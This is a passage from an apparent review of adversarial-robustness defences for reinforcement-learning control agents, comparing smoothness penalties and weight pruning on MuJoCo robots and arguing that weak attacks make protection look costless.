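On HalfCheetah, the same kind of penalty at the same budget lowered PPO's ordinary score by 5% and SAC's by 42%. SAC had found a much faster way to run, so it had more reward to lose. Even with the penalty, it scored higher than every PPO agent in the study. A defence can therefore seem to do little harm to ordinary reward because the undefended agent was mediocre.

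SAC's fast running also seems to have depended on precise observations. Random noise within the budget lowered its score on HalfCheetah from 10985 to 6411, while SAC with the penalty scored 6127 under the same noise. The penalty therefore lowered the score greatly when observations were exact, but only slightly when they were noisy.

On Walker2d, the penalty reduced SAC's ordinary reward by less than 1% and raised its lowest score under attack from 337 to 5180. On Hopper, the undefended SAC agent was already robust, so a defence could improve little. WocaR-RL scored higher than PPO on Hopper and Walker2d but 26% lower on HalfCheetah, although it trained there for 2 million steps and PPO for 5 million. On Ant, WocaR-RL kept its ordinary score, but one learned adversary still reduced its score under attack to −637.

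The budget probably explains part of this pattern, because larger errors can hide more of the differences an agent needs to notice. In 2021, SA-PPO lost ordinary reward on Ant and HalfCheetah, which had a budget of 0.15, but not on the two robots with smaller budgets. But in 2025 the penalty reduced PPO's reward on Ant by less than 2% with the same budget, so the budget alone does not determine how much reward is lost. Comparing different robots can't show how much the budget matters, because they also differ in how precisely they must move. A better test would train agents for several budgets on the same robot.

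### Removing parts of the network

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, looked for protection by pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. They proved that the most an agent can lose under attack is

$$\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants and $\tilde L$ is computed from the sizes of the network's weights. Removing a weight can only keep this limit the same or lower it. The claim in the title concerns this limit, and the agent's actual score under attack can still fall.

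Another bound in the paper includes the cost of pruning:

$$\text{shortfall under attack}\le\text{ordinary shortfall before pruning}+\alpha c\,\mathcal L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert+\alpha c\,\tilde L'\varepsilon.$$

The shortfall is how far the agent's return falls below a chosen reference policy's return. $\Delta\theta$ contains the removed weights, $\mathcal L$ measures how much the network's output depends on its weights, and $\tilde L'$ is the value of $\tilde L$ after pruning. Removing more weights tends to raise the middle term and lower the last term, so moderate pruning may work best. Removing the smallest weights keeps the middle term low.

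Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with the usual budgets. They used PPO with a smoothness penalty as the baseline and averaged scores over five training runs. On Hopper, removing the smallest 30% of weights left the ordinary score unchanged and raised the lowest score under attack by 63%. On HalfCheetah, removing the smallest 90% raised the ordinary score by 2% and the lowest score under attack by 24%.

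These gains are probably overstated, because Pedley and colleagues chose the amount of pruning after seeing the scores. If they had tried ten amounts that made no difference, and the errors were independent, the best would still appear on average about 1.5 standard errors better than the baseline. The worst of the five runs was below the unpruned baseline in 7 of 12 combinations of robot and pruning method. On Walker2d, one method's worst run reached only 22% of the baseline. A learned adversary might have found weaknesses that the four attacks (random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and RS) missed.

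Results from 2026 are also mixed. Ahmed's grid robots gained protection and lost little ordinary reward, but Zongo and Wei's safeguard for drones made near-collisions more common when position data were accurate.

### How weak attacks make protection look free

A defence can seem to protect an agent without lowering its ordinary reward if the tests miss the defence's weaknesses. In the 2025 tests on Walker2d, PPO with a penalty had a higher ordinary score than vanilla PPO. If we exclude adversaries trained by SAC, its lowest score was also higher, at 3967 compared with 1961, so the penalty appeared to improve both. But those adversaries reduced the penalised agent to 281 and the vanilla agent to 540.

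Small details of an attack can change how robust an agent appears. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues also ran the RS attack without the penalty that stabilises its critic. On Hopper, SA-PPO scored 3643 under that version, slightly above its ordinary score of 3523, but 1403 under the full attack. Testing with only the weaker version would have suggested complete protection without any loss of ordinary reward.

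No single attack is strongest against every agent. When a vanilla DDPG agent balanced a pole on a cart, it kept its full score of 1000 under four attacks but fell to 92 under the RS attack. The DDPG agent with a penalty kept 832 under RS but fell to 423 under the critic-based attack. Testing both agents with RS alone would have overstated the benefit of the penalty.

Weak attacks can also influence which defence researchers choose. If they look for the lightest penalty that passes a test, an easy test will lead them to one that lowers ordinary reward only slightly but gives little protection. A stronger test may require a heavier penalty that lowers ordinary reward more.

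### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would give both agents the same network, the same number of training steps and equal tuning. It should also report training time, since a defence can take longer for the same number of steps. In the 2020 Atari experiments, vanilla DQN trained for about 15 hours and SA-DQN with convex relaxation for about 50. Some users might prefer to spend the extra time on a better vanilla agent.

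The comparison would report the ordinary score, the score under random noise and the lowest score from several attacks, and show how all three vary between training runs. The attacks should include adversaries trained by more than one algorithm, with enough attempts against each agent. Researchers should choose settings on one set of runs and report results from another, so that the same lucky runs don't influence both the choice of settings and the reported results.

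For agents with few possible actions, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an additional check called greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the method identifies the actions that a permitted error could trigger, makes the agent take the one it rates lowest, and continues from the resulting state. The time required grows linearly with the length of the episode, whereas the time needed to follow every possible sequence of actions grows exponentially. The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. It may be too low because the calculation can include actions that no error could trigger, or too high because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome later.

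Researchers should report results for several penalty weights, because a single defended agent gives only one combination of ordinary and worst-case return. Testing a range of weights shows how much ordinary reward is lost for each improvement in worst-case return. On HalfCheetah in 2021, this could have shown whether a lighter penalty would have kept most of SA-PPO's protection without losing half the ordinary score.
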